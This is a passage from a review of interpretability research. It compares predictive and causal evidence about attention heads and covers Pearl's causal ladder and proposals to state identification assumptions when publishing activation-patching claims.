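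This reversal appears when Li and colleagues sort the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sort them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is the information available for a prediction, ablating either kind tends to weaken the rule. A quarter of the heads whose ablation would be expected to strengthen the rule behave differently on the new strings. So the predictive patterns conflict with the ablation results less than the reversal alone suggests.

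A second experiment shows more clearly that a component can predict a model's behavior while having little effect on it. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the main verb's auxiliary to produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". Of the 59 models with an early attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% preferred the right rule. Ablating these heads changed the average probability of the right auxiliary by less than one percentage point. Having such a head is only modestly predictive, though, since the published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models preferred the right rule.

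The bracket models also show why an ablation on familiar inputs can mislead. Ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and their effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation is probably weak partly because accuracy near 100% can hide damage. But 18 of the one-layer models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule they did not follow on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule is left over from early training. If so, ablating the components behind it would probably have had no effect on familiar strings, even though those components determine the answer on new ones.

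Li and colleagues conclude that interpretability should also aim to predict behaviour on unseen data, whether or not the internal patterns cause that behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where researchers can link red hair with response to painkillers without a causal test. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) takes the opposing view for models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. It warns that patterns in these vectors may correlate with an answer without producing it, and uses interventions to test whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour.

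The two views are compatible if one separates prediction from explanation. The same training process can produce both a head and a rule, and the head then predicts the rule as long as that process stays the same. Someone who wants to change the rule needs to know what the head does. Causes may also be the better predictors. *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jing Huang and others that Li and colleagues cite, reports that causal features predicted errors on simulated unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal ones. Predicting from a population of models also requires many similarly trained models whose behaviour on the new inputs is known, which researchers rarely have for a large model.

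### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues classify claims using Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs.

| Rung | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Does A vary with B? | Do models with a bracket-tracking head follow the nesting rule? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does ablating eight heads lower accuracy on sentences? |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | A model has complied with a harmful request. Which change to its activations would have made it refuse? |

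Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They assigned claims to rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the count may include claims whose authors used these words loosely. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

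Evidence from the right rung of the causal ladder can still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, ablating the eight heads cannot show whether they weigh evidence or produce the words "yes" and "no", but testing them with different answer words might.

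The ladder fits the studies above fairly well. The study of bracket strings used associations to make predictions, which belongs on the lowest rung. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, similarity analysis shows that some heads' outputs vary with the concept, and steering shows that their summed output can change an answer. Neither result shows that the model relies on these heads in ordinary prompts.

However, evidence from a higher rung of the causal ladder may still fail to hold on other inputs. Ablations are interventions, but in the bracket models, ablations on familiar strings poorly predicted the effects of the same ablations on new strings. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of transportability and recommend stating the conditions under which a conclusion should transfer. They make the same point against a 2025 proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability by its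 success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that such success carries over only if the task rules out explanations that would work there but fail elsewhere.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a rule for publishing causal claims. Authors should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the identification assumptions (the conditions under which the evidence supports the causal conclusion). For each core assumption, authors should report a test, analyse how a violation would change the results, or state what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would follow if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu take this practice from econometrics.

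For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

- The chosen components include every causal pathway.
- The patch does not activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

A large patching effect does not by itself support any of these assumptions. For example, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that violated the second assumption but still produced successful interventions. Lin and Liu argue that papers often report such a success as if it established the causal claim.

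Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in part. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, though three included a partial check. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. Their account of the IOI study also appears to contain an error, since it mentions 10 patched heads and the published circuit has 26.

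They report that a larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section. But its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have known whether the main text had one. The coders also often disagreed about how much a paper disclosed. Their agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The main support for the rule is therefore Lin and Liu's argument that a causal claim is incomplete without its assumptions.

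The evidence-aggregation study already follows part of this advice. It numbers the assumptions behind its theorems and states that the heads may affect only the choice between "yes" and "no". Lin and Liu's rule covers only causal claims, so it would not apply to the predictions in the study of bracket strings. Those predictions still assume that new models are trained similarly enough to preserve the link between heads and rules.

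None of the three assumptions Lin and Liu list for activation patching covers the inputs, so a paper could satisfy all three on one set of prompts and still be wrong about the next. A fourth assumption could state which prompts the claim extends to and why the same effect is expected there. For *Causality ≠ Invariance*, it would be that the influential heads should matter in all the tested formats, but that a function vector should steer reliably only in the format it came from.
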